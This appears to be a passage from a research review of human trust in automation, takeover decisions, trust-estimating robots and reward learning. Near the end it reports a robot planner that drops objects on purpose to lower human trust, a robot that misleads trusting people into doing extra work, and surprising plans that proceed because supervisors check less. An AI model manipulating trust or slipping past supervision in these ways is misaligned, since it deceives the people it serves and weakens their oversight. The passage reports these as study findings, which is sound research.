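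Following a less accurate aid some of the time can improve accuracy. If the poor aid's errors were independent of the students' own, someone as accurate as the average student could have used it to reach about 84%, by requiring stronger evidence before disagreeing with it. The students reached only 79%, so they may have given the advice the wrong weight or looked at the bars less carefully once they had it. An operator who must either leave a controller on or take over can't combine the two judgements this way. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the rule as an account of how people use advice than of when they take over.

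In the other study, *Human mismatches and preferences for automation*, Abdul Rani, Sinclair and Case (2000) tested whether machining operators' preferred level of automation was related to their skill, age, work experience, self-confidence and trust. Some of the results contradicted earlier research. According to Williams and colleagues, operators with both high trust and high self-confidence tended to prefer more automation, much as participants in the penguin game who rated both highly often used the assistant.

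This result is weaker evidence against the rule than it may seem. Operators who rate both trust and self-confidence highly may still rate trust higher, and the rule predicts that an operator with trust at 9 and self-confidence at 8 will prefer automation. Operators' stated preferences may also differ from what they do when a machine starts to drift. But the result does suggest that self-confidence need not push people towards manual control. An operator who is sure they can rescue the process may feel safer leaving the automation on.

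### Risk when the automation never fails

When an experimenter introduces faults, a takeover may just be a response to an error. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) ruled out that explanation by using automation that never failed. Sixteen people travelled through a simulated city in a car that could control its own speed and steering. They did not know the automation was fully reliable, and the researchers told them to be ready to take control to avoid an accident. They could otherwise switch the automation on and off as they liked.

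Construction zones along the route forced the car to merge into the left lane near workers. At some intersections, the simulation paused while drivers rated their trust in the automation, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident, each from 0 to 100. The researchers then fitted a separate model to each driver. In the model, each rating changes from one second to the next by an equation of the same form. For trust it is:

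T(k+1) = aT(k) + b·d(k) + c

Here k is the time in seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The coefficient a sets the inertia of trust, b is the effect of a construction zone, and c allows trust to rise or fall steadily over the drive. Perceived risk and workload have their own coefficients. The driver uses the automation if at least one of these conditions holds:

- trust is above the driver's trust threshold
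- perceived risk is below the driver's risk threshold
- workload is above the driver's workload threshold

A driver therefore takes over only when trust is low, risk is high and workload is low, by that driver's own standards. The model applies a separate threshold to each of these ratings, whereas Gao and Lee's threshold applies to the gap between trust and self-confidence, which this model does not include.

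Suppose a driver's thresholds are 70 for trust, 30 for risk and 80 for workload. On a quiet street, the driver rates trust at 60, risk at 20 and workload at 40. The driver leaves the automation on because the risk is low, even though trust is below its threshold. In a construction zone, trust is still 60, but perceived risk rises to 50 and the driver takes over.

The table shows which thresholds accounted for changes of mode in the fitted models.

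| Thresholds that changed the predicted mode | Number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Trust only | 6 |
| Risk only | 3 |
| Trust and risk | 2 |
| Trust and workload | 1 |
| None | 4 |

Trust, risk or both accounted for the predicted changes of 11 drivers. Workload mattered for only one, perhaps because the drivers had no second task.

For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model matched the mode they were using more than 80% of the time. Rare switches can inflate this figure, as they can for Lee and Moray's allocation equation. For three drivers, the model never predicted a switch. It was still right 90% of the time for one of them and all the time for the other two, so those two cannot have switched in the part of the drive that the researchers analysed. The model was right only about 60% of the time for two of the 11 drivers whose choices it attributed to trust or risk.

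Jeevanandam and Jain also fitted the model to the first half of the drive and tested it on the second, using the seven drivers it had described best. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them but below 41% for two. For one driver, about five minutes of data were enough to predict all three takeovers in the second half.

This design also makes it hard to tell whether trust or perceived risk caused a takeover. Construction zones tended to lower trust and raise perceived risk at the same time, so either threshold could reproduce a takeover at the start of a zone. Timing can help separate them. Perceived risk generally changed fastest and trust slowest, so a driver who responds to risk might return to automation sooner after the zone than one who responds to trust. But a single drive has few switches from which to estimate this difference.

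Risk can change a driver's choice without changing their view of who drives better. A simple way to see this is to compare the expected benefit of taking over with its cost. A driver who weighs the two would take over when:

(p_A − p_M) × L > E

In this inequality, p_A is the driver's estimate of the chance of an accident with the automation on, and p_M is their estimate for driving by hand. L is how bad the accident would be, and E is the extra effort of manual driving.

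For example, a driver on a quiet street may put the chance of a crash in the next minute at 2 in 10,000 with the automation and 1 in 10,000 by hand. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000 units and the effort of driving manually for that minute counts as 5, taking over prevents an expected loss of only 1 unit and isn't worth the effort. In a construction zone, the driver puts the chances at 20 and 10 in 10,000. The automation still seems twice as dangerous as manual driving, but taking over now prevents an expected loss of 10 units, which is more than the effort. The confidence-versus-trust rule would predict manual driving on both roads, because the driver thinks it is safer on both.

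The driver would make the same choice if the chances had stayed at 2 and 1 in 10,000 but a crash had become ten times worse, perhaps because of the workers in the road. A driver can therefore take over because of a belief about how likely a crash is or a judgement of how much it would matter. Jeevanandam and Jain asked about the "current risk of an accident", which is closer to a question about probability, but drivers may also give a higher rating when they are thinking of a worse accident.

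### Workload and the effort of manual control

Pilots often do several tasks at once, so effort may matter more to them than it did to the drivers. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army report, compared what 17 military aviators said about automation with how they used it. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored a system and handled communications at the same time. They could automate any task at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance fell below a set level. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

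Before the experiment, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in another about their trust in the automation they had just used. Those with a higher general tendency reported more trust after the trials, but neither measure significantly predicted how much they used the automation. The automation's reliability made no significant difference to how much they used it either.

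The type of task affected whether the aviators chose automation. Without a prompt, they automated resource management on 59 of 68 occasions (17 aviators in four trials) and tracking on 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Resource management and tracking need continual attention, so automating them frees more attention for the other tasks. Workload also mattered when the system prompted the aviators to automate. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

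These results count more against the idea that trust alone determines use than against the confidence-versus-trust rule. Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence, and an aviator who finds tracking difficult may automate it because they doubt their ability to do it by hand, as the rule predicts. The trust questionnaire also covered the automation as a whole, while the aviators made a separate choice for each task. With only 17 aviators, the lack of a significant relationship does not show that trust had no effect.

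It is also unclear how much effort the automation saved. The aviators scored higher when they used it more, but did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automated tasks. Operators may therefore hand over work because they expect relief, even if supervising the machine is almost as demanding as doing the work themselves.

Experiments that change a task's difficulty can help separate the effects of effort and self-confidence. Patton (2023) reports three in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. In the first, people managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. They used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, in line with the rule. Making the work harder changed neither their use of automation nor their self-confidence. The rule can explain this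 result, because difficulty should not affect automation use if trust and self-confidence stay the same.

In the second experiment, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of automation differed between the easiest and the hardest levels, so a large enough change in difficulty may affect use. But Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so he could not tell whether they had changed with the difficulty. The third experiment studied how difficult people felt the same task was. Both perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence influenced their use of automation.

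Perceived workload may therefore be a separate cause, and it may explain why one person uses automation for a task that another does by hand. But people who find a task tiring may also start to doubt that they are doing it well. To separate the effect of workload from that of self-confidence, an experimenter could add a second task that takes effort but leaves performance on the main task unchanged, then check that self-confidence also stays the same.

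Operators may accept poor automation if the alternative is to fall behind. In pasteurisation research that *Understanding Is Key* describes, participants used an unreliable controller when a fault or other condition made the plant impossible to manage by hand. The rule can also explain this if the operators recognised that they could not cope. Saving effort is a reason to use automation even when people could do better themselves. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes people who rely on flawed automation to save their attention for other tasks. It also cites evidence that automation may make performance worse than having no aid once its reliability falls below about 70–75%. Wiczorek and Meyer's poor aid was at the bottom of that range.

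*Understanding Is Key* notes that operators who are already overloaded are more likely to stop using automation if one of its wrong decisions causes them further problems. A high workload can therefore make people keep automation on or switch it off, depending on whether they expect it to save or add work.

### Responsibility for the result

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that their students followed the poor aid because they thought of it as a teammate. They compare this with research on advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice novices gave them. The experts may not have wanted to reject well-meant help completely. Even novices took no more than 40% of the advice they received. A student with a good aid might likewise override some of its correct answers to contribute something. This would explain why students used the poor aid too much and the good one too little,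 but Wiczorek and Meyer did not measure how responsible the students felt.

The cited research also suggests that responsibility can make people either more or less willing to rely on help. People took more advice from others when a decision was important, perhaps to share responsibility for it. In another study, people working with a machine did more of the task by hand as the risk increased. An operator who could make a serious mistake might leave the decision to the machine to avoid taking all the blame, or might take over to avoid having to explain afterwards why they left it to a machine.

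The effect may also depend on whether the partner is a human or automation. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared trust in the two in a pair of experiments with a simulated industrial process. The second experiment measured how trustworthy operators thought they would seem to a human partner. This belief was crucial to how they divided the work with a human partner, but not with automation.

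Unlike an ordinary pump controller, a human colleague can form an opinion of the operator. An operator who fears seeming unreliable might give a colleague control of the pump to avoid making a mistake in front of them, or might keep it to show that they can manage. Either choice depends on what the operator believes the colleague thinks of them, which the difference between trust and self-confidence does not include. Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people who work together would benefit from judging more accurately how others see them.

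Responsibility can also make the same accident worse for an operator under one mode than under the other. If L_A is the cost of an accident with the automation on and L_M its cost under manual control, the operator takes over when:

p_A × L_A − p_M × L_M > E

Suppose an operator puts the chance of spoiling a batch at 2% with the automation and 3% by hand. They expect to be in much more trouble if they let the machine spoil it, so L_A is 200 and L_M is 100. The expected loss is 4 with the automation and 3 by hand, so the operator takes over if the extra effort of manual control adds less than 1. The confidence-versus-trust rule would predict that they stay in automatic control, because they think the machine is less likely to fail.

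### Faults that leave little time

An operator's choice is harder to interpret when a fault develops quickly. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied trust in automation that can change its share of the task and make decisions itself when time is critical. They consider such automation necessary for safety, but say it is not obvious that people will accept it.

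Automatic shutdown is needed because operators sometimes cannot react in time. If a plant will fail in six seconds and the operator needs ten to recognise the fault and respond, the operator cannot prevent the failure by taking over. If the controller stays on during those six seconds, that is not evidence that the operator trusted it. Nor is an automatic shutdown evidence of what the operator would have chosen.

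Time pressure can also cause early takeovers. An operator who would have time to correct a fault may let the automation continue and watch for trouble. If a fault might leave no time to respond, the operator has a reason to take over in advance, even if the automation has performed well so far. This differs from losing trust after an error, because the operator may think a fault unlikely and still want to be in control if one occurs.

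### When users interrupt AI agents

People who use AI agents now make some of the same choices as plant operators. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and its user can stop it or give it new instructions along the way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code.

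By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls auto-approval. According to Blockchain News, new users used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

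In these results, experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often, which suggests that not every interruption is a sign of distrust. The difference between trust and self-confidence cannot explain both changes if it pushes people either towards automation or away from it. The changes are easier to understand as a shift in how users supervise the agent. Users who approve every step can reject a bad command before it runs. With auto-approval, they have to watch the agent and interrupt it when they object.

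Longer turns could have a similar effect. If a user objects to 1% of an agent's actions and stops it each time, they will interrupt about 5% of turns with five actions and 9% of turns with nine, even though their standards and trust are the same. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks, so the kind of work they give the agent may also matter. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

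Auto-approval, too, can reflect more than trust. The study's text, which The Greek Courier reposted, describes the gradual shift as a sign of accumulating trust, but adds that some users may be changing the default settings to suit themselves. Someone might also turn the requests off because they are tired of clicking, without trusting the agent any more. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic says that repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

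More active supervision therefore explains experienced users' higher interruption rate at least as well as lower trust in the agent does. An interruption is not always a takeover, since the user may correct the agent and let it continue. A stronger test would have users rate their trust and self-confidence just before and after they interrupt, and record whether they then do the work by hand.

### Beliefs, stakes and effort

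When perceived risk means how likely an operator thinks an accident is, it reflects a belief, as trust and self-confidence do. So does the operator's estimate of how much time a fault would leave them. All of these can be wrong, and better information could change them without changing what the operator wants.

Stakes are how much an outcome matters to the operator. They include the harm an accident would do, the blame the operator would face for it, and the operator's wish to seem trustworthy to a colleague. The operator's guess at the colleague's opinion, however, is a belief. Two operators with the same beliefs about a pump can make different choices because one minds more than the other about being responsible for a spoiled batch.

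Workload, approval fatigue and the trouble of switching modes are all matters of effort. An operator may know exactly how poor a controller is and still leave it on to save attention for an alarm. An account of the operator's reward should include both effort and stakes, but they have different implications for design, because a machine can reduce the effort of supervision without changing how it performs the task.

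Some causes fall under more than one heading. A difficult task can make operators doubt themselves and tire them, and operators who rate a risk as high may think an accident is likely or that it would be severe. Any of these could lead a driver to take over at a construction zone, and a threshold fitted only to takeover times would be the same in each case.

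## Robots that infer trust from takeovers

In the reward-learning example, a learner assumed what the pump operator believed and worked out what the operator wanted. Several groups of roboticists have built robots that do the reverse. The designers decide in advance how good each outcome is, and the robot uses takeovers to estimate how much a person trusts it. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

P(trust | takeover) ∝ P(takeover | reward, trust) × P(trust)

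Here the reward is fixed, and the robot compares levels of trust instead of candidate rewards. If a person stops the robot from doing something it does well, and stopping it is a poor choice under that reward, the robot infers that the person expected it to fail. It can then plan around that expectation or try to change it.

### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe people who stopped a robot arm from picking up a wine glass because they were afraid it would break, although the arm could have moved it safely. The team's task is to clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the person can stay put or intervene and move the object themselves. The researchers set these payoffs:

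| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success is worth more than an intervention because it saves the person effort. Dropping a sealed bottle does no harm, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks.

The model predicts the person's choice in two steps. Trust, θ, runs from 1 to 7 and determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object:

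b = S(γθ + η)

S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve like the one Gao and Lee fitted, but it runs from 0 to 1. The coefficients γ and η differ between objects, so the same level of trust can go with near certainty about a bottle and serious doubt about the glass. The belief and the payoffs then give the probability that the person stays put:

P(stay put) = S(b × payoff for success + (1 − b) × payoff for failure)

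The sum in brackets is the expected payoff of letting the robot try. Intervening always has a payoff of 0, so a person who expects exactly 0 from the robot lets it try half the time. This follows the softmax rule, under which people usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference in payoff is large.

For the glass, the expected payoff is 3b − 9(1 − b), which is positive only if the person thinks the robot has more than a 75% chance of success. The table gives the model's probability that the person will intervene for three beliefs.

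| Belief in success | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| 75% | 32% | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% | 20% | 14% |

An intervention on the glass therefore reveals much more about the person's belief than one on a bottle. Suppose the robot considers only two levels of trust, equally likely at first. A person with low trust believes the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with any object, and a person with high trust believes it has a 90% chance. The person intervenes on the glass 86% of the time if trust is low and 14% of the time if it is high, so after an intervention the robot puts the probability of low trust at 86%. For a bottle, the rates are 35% and 29%, so an intervention raises the probability of low trust only from 50% to 55%.

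The bottle column also shows a weakness in the equation, which predicts that even a person who is certain the robot will succeed intervenes on 27% of bottles. The prediction is this high because one point is a small gain and the model has no separate parameter for how consistently people choose the better option.

After each choice, the robot also updates its estimate of the person's trust based on the outcome they just saw. It uses a linear equation like Lee and Moray's, in which trust moves from θ to αθ + β plus random variation, with different values of α and β for each object and outcome. In the fitted version, successes raise trust, especially when it is low, and failures lower it, especially when it is high. Interventions leave trust the same or slightly lower, so early interventions can keep it low through the closed loop that Lee and See described.

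### How much trust improves the prediction

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues showed 222 people videos of the robot and asked whether they would intervene. The participants knew the payoffs, and after each object they answered Muir's questions about predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. The researchers then compared the model with a version in which the belief about each object never changes.

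The comparison used log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the choices people actually made. Values closer to 0 are better. The model with trust scored −153.37 and the model without it scored −156.40. This gain is small given that the trust model uses two coefficients per object and the other uses one. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common correction for the advantage of extra coefficients, each one must add at least one point of log-likelihood. The three extra coefficients added 3.03 points in total, so by that standard the models are about equally good.

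In the data, people intervened less when their trust was higher, especially with the glass. But part of this pattern could come from lasting differences between people. Someone who generally likes robots may give high trust ratings and rarely intervene, even if changes in their trust never affect whether they intervene.

### Why the robot moved the bottles first

The robot chooses its actions with a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of model Williams and colleagues used for the penguin game, but with rewards added. Trust is the hidden state, and the robot looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total payoff. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that assumed people's beliefs never change. That robot took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass and then the can.

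The trust-aware robot started with the bottles. People are fairly likely to let it move a bottle even if they distrust it, because they lose nothing if it fails. Each success raises their trust, so they are more likely not to intervene when it later reaches for the glass. In both tests the robot always succeeded and estimated trust without seeing the participants' ratings.

In the online test of 201 people, interventions were 54% lower for the can and 31% lower for the glass than with the other robot. In the laboratory, where 20 people worked with a real arm, they were 100% lower for the can and 71% lower for the glass. Each laboratory group had ten people, and each person decided about the glass only once, so the 71% difference could be two interventions instead of seven.

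Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by the larger effect of early successes. People who let the other robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once, which offset the effect of everyone else's interventions on the average. The benefit of starting with bottles would then be that trust is high when the robot reaches for the glass.

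The tests don't show how much estimating each person's trust helped the robot. A robot that moved the bottles first for everyone, without estimating trust, might have done just as well.

### Failing on purpose

High trust is a problem if the robot is unreliable. Chen and colleagues considered a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person intervenes. But a person who has just watched the robot clear the rest of the table is less likely to intervene. When the researchers recalculated the plan, the robot went for the glass first, while trust was still low.

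They then let the robot fail deliberately and reduced the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. In the new plan, the robot reaches for the can first to test how much the person trusts it. If the person intervenes, the robot infers that trust is already low and reaches for the glass. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot drops the bottles on purpose to reduce trust and leaves the glass until last.

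The lower reward for bottles helps make dropping them worthwhile. Dropping all three loses at most 0.9 points, and an intervention on the glass saves 7.8 points on average, so the drops are worthwhile if they make that intervention at least about 12 percentage points more likely. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase in likelihood would have to be about 38 percentage points.

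This plan scored an average of −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The simulated people followed the fitted model, and Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on real participants. They also assumed in their model that people do not expect the robot to deceive them and that trust depends mainly on the robot's perceived ability. Someone who realised that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose might lose trust in its honesty, which the model does not represent.

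Robots can also exploit trust. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) gives an example in which a robot and a person share the work of carrying plates, and the person is unsure of the robot's objective. The robot misleads a trusting person into carrying extra plates, but carries all the plates itself when the person reasons about its strategy.

A robot that can communicate can also influence trust through what it says. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates the effect of different messages after a failed delivery. When the robot denied making a mistake, people with high trust had an 88% chance of keeping it, but those with low trust always stayed at that level. Successful deliveries could repair low trust. The best response to a failure may therefore depend on how much the person already trusted the robot.

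### Estimating trust every few seconds

Chen's robot had only five choices from which to estimate a person's trust. In 2015, Xu and Dudek had developed OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), a model for continuous supervision. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes how OPTIMo works and tests it with 21 roboticists who supervised a simulated drone. The drone used a camera to follow coastlines, roads and forest paths, and the supervisor could take over the steering at any time with a gamepad stick.

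OPTIMo keeps a probability for every level of trust between 0 and 1. In each short window of time, such as three seconds, it first predicts how trust has changed from the robot's performance:

expected trust = previous trust + w₀ + w₁ × performance + w₂ × change in performance

Performance is 1 if the drone detected a boundary to follow throughout the window and 0 if it never did. OPTIMo then compares the prediction with what the supervisor did, using this equation for the probability of a takeover:

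P(takeover) = S(v₀ + v₁ × trust + v₂ × change in trust + v₃ × outside cause)

The outside cause is 1 when the supervisor has another reason to steer, such as sending the drone to a new target, and 0 otherwise. OPTIMo raises the probability of trust levels that would explain the supervisor's behaviour and lowers that of the rest. Supervisors could also press buttons to report gaining or losing trust, and they rated their trust after each session. The model learns separate coefficients for each person.

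For one supervisor, expected trust rose by 0.0064 in each three-second window when the drone performed well. It fell by 0.0118 in the first window of a failure and by 0.0089 in each later one. After a 15-second failure, the drone would need about 21 seconds of good performance to regain the lost trust.

The same supervisor's coefficients for takeovers were v₀ = 131.2, v₁ = −157.1, v₂ = −9,887 and v₃ = 83.84. If trust is steady at 0.8 and there is no outside cause, the sum is 5.52 and the chance of a takeover is 99.6%. At a steady 0.87, the chance is 0.4%, so the model works almost like a switch with a threshold at a trust of about 0.84.

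But trust is seldom steady in this model, and the coefficient for change in trust is very large. If trust changes as expected, a failing drone makes a takeover almost certain at any level of trust. While the drone performs well, a takeover becomes likely only when trust is below about 0.43. For this supervisor, a takeover is therefore better evidence that trust has just fallen than that it is low. When the supervisor has an outside reason to take over, the model predicts a takeover even at full, steady trust, so the takeover is almost no evidence about trust.

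Xu fitted the model to this supervisor's first five sessions and tested it on the next five. The model correctly predicted whether the supervisor intervened in 72% of the windows. Its estimates of the trust ratings had a typical error of 0.09, though there were only five ratings to predict.

The data from all 21 supervisors support using takeovers as evidence of trust, because trust ratings were more closely related to how often supervisors intervened than to how often the drone failed by its own measure. But when the supervisors flew the same courses again, they intervened about as often as before, even though their ratings had changed. Two runs with similar takeovers can therefore come from people with different levels of trust.

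Later researchers changed how the model treats experience. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combines OPTIMo with Lee and Moray's trust equation and accounts for the person's performance as well as the robot's. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) criticises models of OPTIMo's type for not describing how trust stabilises over repeated work. In OPTIMo, a given failure has the same expected effect after an hour as after a minute. The 2024 paper instead uses a Beta distribution, which Guo and Yang used to make trust stabilise in a model that doesn't need takeovers.

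### Planning a route around the driver's trust

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) used a takeover model of the same form as Chen's to choose routes for an automated car. The car scored 3 points for dealing safely with a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle in its lane and 1 for an oncoming truck in the next lane. A failure scored −9 with the pedestrian, −6 with the obstacle and 0 with the truck. Manual driving scored 0, and a stretch of road with no incident scored 5.

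One hundred people watched videos of the three incidents and decided whether they would take over. Adding trust to the model improved its log-likelihood from −446.83 to −359.37, a far larger gain than Chen and colleagues found. Lasting differences between people may again explain part of the gain, because the version without trust gave every participant the same belief about each type of incident.

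The planner that used trust chose a route with the truck first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. The planner that did not use trust chose a route with the pedestrian first and the truck last. Eleven people drove each route in a simulator. Those on the trust-based route took over less often and scored more points. The car handled every incident safely, so drivers could lose points only by taking over. The higher score is therefore not separate evidence of a better drive. But drivers on the trust-based route also gave generally more positive survey answers, including about how safe the car was and how well the route suited them.

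On the trust-based route, the drivers' trust rose after the truck and along the empty road, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. It did not simply build up, as the robot's successes with the bottles would suggest. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the harder and riskier incidents caused these falls. The planner may therefore have succeeded partly by postponing the incidents most likely to lower trust.

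### Attention to a second task

A person may also take over because they happen to be watching. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) added attention to a model of trust. Participants used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot could try to collect an object or ask the person to do it by remote control. If it tried, the person could rely on it or interrupt.

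The researchers used performance on the ball task as a measure of engagement in that task, from 0 to 10. When an obstacle blocked the robot's direct path to an object, the fitted probability of relying on it was:

P(rely) = S(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

With trust at 7 and engagement at 8, the probability is 87%. It falls to 82% if trust drops by two points, and to 75% if engagement drops by two points instead. When nothing blocked the path, people nearly always relied on the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava point out that people who distrust the robot may watch it more closely and neglect the ball, so some of the effect of engagement may be an effect of trust.

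Their trust equation carries over 92% of trust from one trial to the next and adds an amount for the latest event, about 0.77 for a success and 0.52 for a request for help on a hard object. The researchers conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust. By their equation, this depends on the starting level. A request on a hard object raises trust from 4 to 4.2 but leaves trust of 7 almost unchanged at 6.96.

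The robot used these equations to decide when to ask for help. It estimated trust and engagement from people's choices to rely or interrupt and from their performance with the ball, without asking for ratings. On hard objects, it asked for help when either engagement or trust was low. Five people tested it against a robot that always tried to collect the object itself. The median score rose from 57 to 65.75 points, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Some of the fall could be because a robot that asks for help makes fewer attempts that people can interrupt. The researchers had fitted the equations to data from only 11 people.

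*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* models interventions that can be large or small. In the study, 51 participants supervised a formation of robots searching for survivors and used a slider to make the formation wider or narrower. A wide formation searched faster, while a narrow one detected survivors more reliably. The model treats the slider setting as a linear function of trust. It can use coefficients from a group of similar people, so a robot does not have to collect enough ratings to fit a new model for each supervisor. But a supervisor might also narrow the formation because they care more about not missing a survivor than about speed.

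### Rewards chosen by the designers

Robots can infer trust from takeovers in this way only if their designers already know what people want. Chen and colleagues told participants the payoffs, but paid them the same amount whatever they scored. Sheng and colleagues gave manual driving 0 points to encourage people to relax or read while the car drove. Someone who enjoys driving may take over from a car they trust completely, and the planner would treat this as a sign of distrust. The researchers also calculated routes for different balances between trust, distance and energy use, but the driver or designer still has to choose one.

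The payoff tables also contain an assumption about self-confidence. An intervention on the wine glass is always worth 0, as if the person could never drop it. Chen's model therefore can't distinguish someone who doesn't intervene because their own hands are unsteady from someone who trusts the robot, whereas the confidence-versus-trust rule can.

People's preferences affect the coefficients of the takeover models in OPTIMo and in Mangalindan and Srivastava's work, even though these models have no payoff table. A supervisor who minds every small departure from the coastline will intervene often, and OPTIMo can learn this as a personal tendency to take over. If the supervisor later becomes stricter, perhaps because the next survey needs greater accuracy, OPTIMo's coefficients stay the same and the extra takeovers lower its estimate of trust.

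Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, describe a robot that follows the plan its supervisor expects, or explains itself, while trust is low, and switches to more efficient but more surprising plans once trust is high. Supervisors in the model check the robot less often as their trust grows. A surprising plan may then go ahead because the supervisor didn't see it, so the lack of a takeover doesn't show that the supervisor would have approved. The researchers avoid this question by assuming that the robot's own account of the task, including its goal, is correct.

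Chen and colleagues list their hand-written reward as a limitation and suggest learning the reward from demonstrations. The robot would then have to estimate trust and reward together. When a person reached for the wine glass, it would have to consider that they might trust the robot but care more about the glass than the hand-written reward values imply.

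## What a learner gets wrong when it reads distrust as a penalty

A robot can use takeovers to estimate trust if its designers have already fixed the penalty for a broken glass. A reward learner has to infer that penalty from what the supervisor does. If it assumes that the supervisor knows how reliable the robot is, it can explain a takeover only by the penalty. It therefore overestimates the penalty when the supervisor trusts the robot too little and underestimates it when the supervisor trusts the robot too much.

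The wine glass example shows how large the error can be. The calculations here are new and combine the payoff table from Chen and colleagues with invented reliabilities and beliefs.

### A distrusted robot

If a safe move scores 3 points, a breakage −9 and a takeover 0, a supervisor should let the robot try only when they think its chance of success is above 75%.

Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time, but the supervisor believes it succeeds only 60% of the time. The supervisor expects an attempt to be worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points and takes over. At the robot's real success rate, an attempt is worth 2.4 points, so the takeover is a mistake, though it is sensible given what the supervisor believes.

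Now suppose a learner knows the 95% figure, the 3 points for success and the 0 for a takeover, but not the loss from a breakage, L. If it assumes that the supervisor also knows the 95% figure, it can explain the takeover only if:

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × L < 0

This requires L to be more than 57. The real loss is 9, so the learner has misread a mistaken belief about the robot as a penalty for broken glass at least six times the real loss.

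That calculation treats the supervisor as perfectly consistent. Under the softmax rule, a supervisor who expects −1.8 points takes over about 86% of the time. A learner that measures this rate over many attempts can fit an exact loss of 93.

The loss has to be so large because the robot rarely fails. Each extra point of loss lowers the value of an attempt by only 0.05, so it takes a very large loss to explain the supervisor's caution. If S is the payoff for success, F the payoff for failure and p the robot's real success rate, the softmax learner's estimate is:

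fitted F = F + (b − p)(S − F) / (1 − p)

The error is the supervisor's mistake about the robot's success rate, multiplied by what is at stake and divided by the robot's failure rate. Throughout the table, the supervisor believes the robot succeeds 60% of the time, and the real loss is 9.

| Real success rate | Loss inferred from a perfectly consistent supervisor | Loss fitted with softmax |
|---|---|---|
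| 60% | more than 4.5 | 9 |
| 75% | more than 9 | 16 |
| 90% | more than 27 | 45 |
| 95% | more than 57 | 93 |
| 99% | more than 297 | 477 |

The learner estimates the loss correctly only in the first row, where the supervisor's belief is accurate. If engineers improve the robot without convincing the supervisor that it has improved, the learner's estimate gets worse.

### An overtrusted robot

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the robot succeeds only half the time, but the supervisor believes it succeeds 90% of the time. The supervisor expects each attempt to gain 1.8 points and lets the robot try about 86% of the time, but each attempt actually loses the team 3 points on average.

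A learner that assumes the supervisor knows about the 50% success rate has to account for the supervisor allowing this. The failure payoff that fits is +0.6, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8. By this estimate, a broken glass has a small positive value to the supervisor.

Designers could rule out such an absurd answer by requiring the failure payoff to be 0 or less. The learner would then estimate it as 0, which predicts that the supervisor lets the robot try 82% of the time instead of 86%. Few data sets would reveal such a small difference. The model would plausibly describe someone who doesn't mind broken glass, so the designers might not notice the error, and a robot that used the model would keep dropping glasses.

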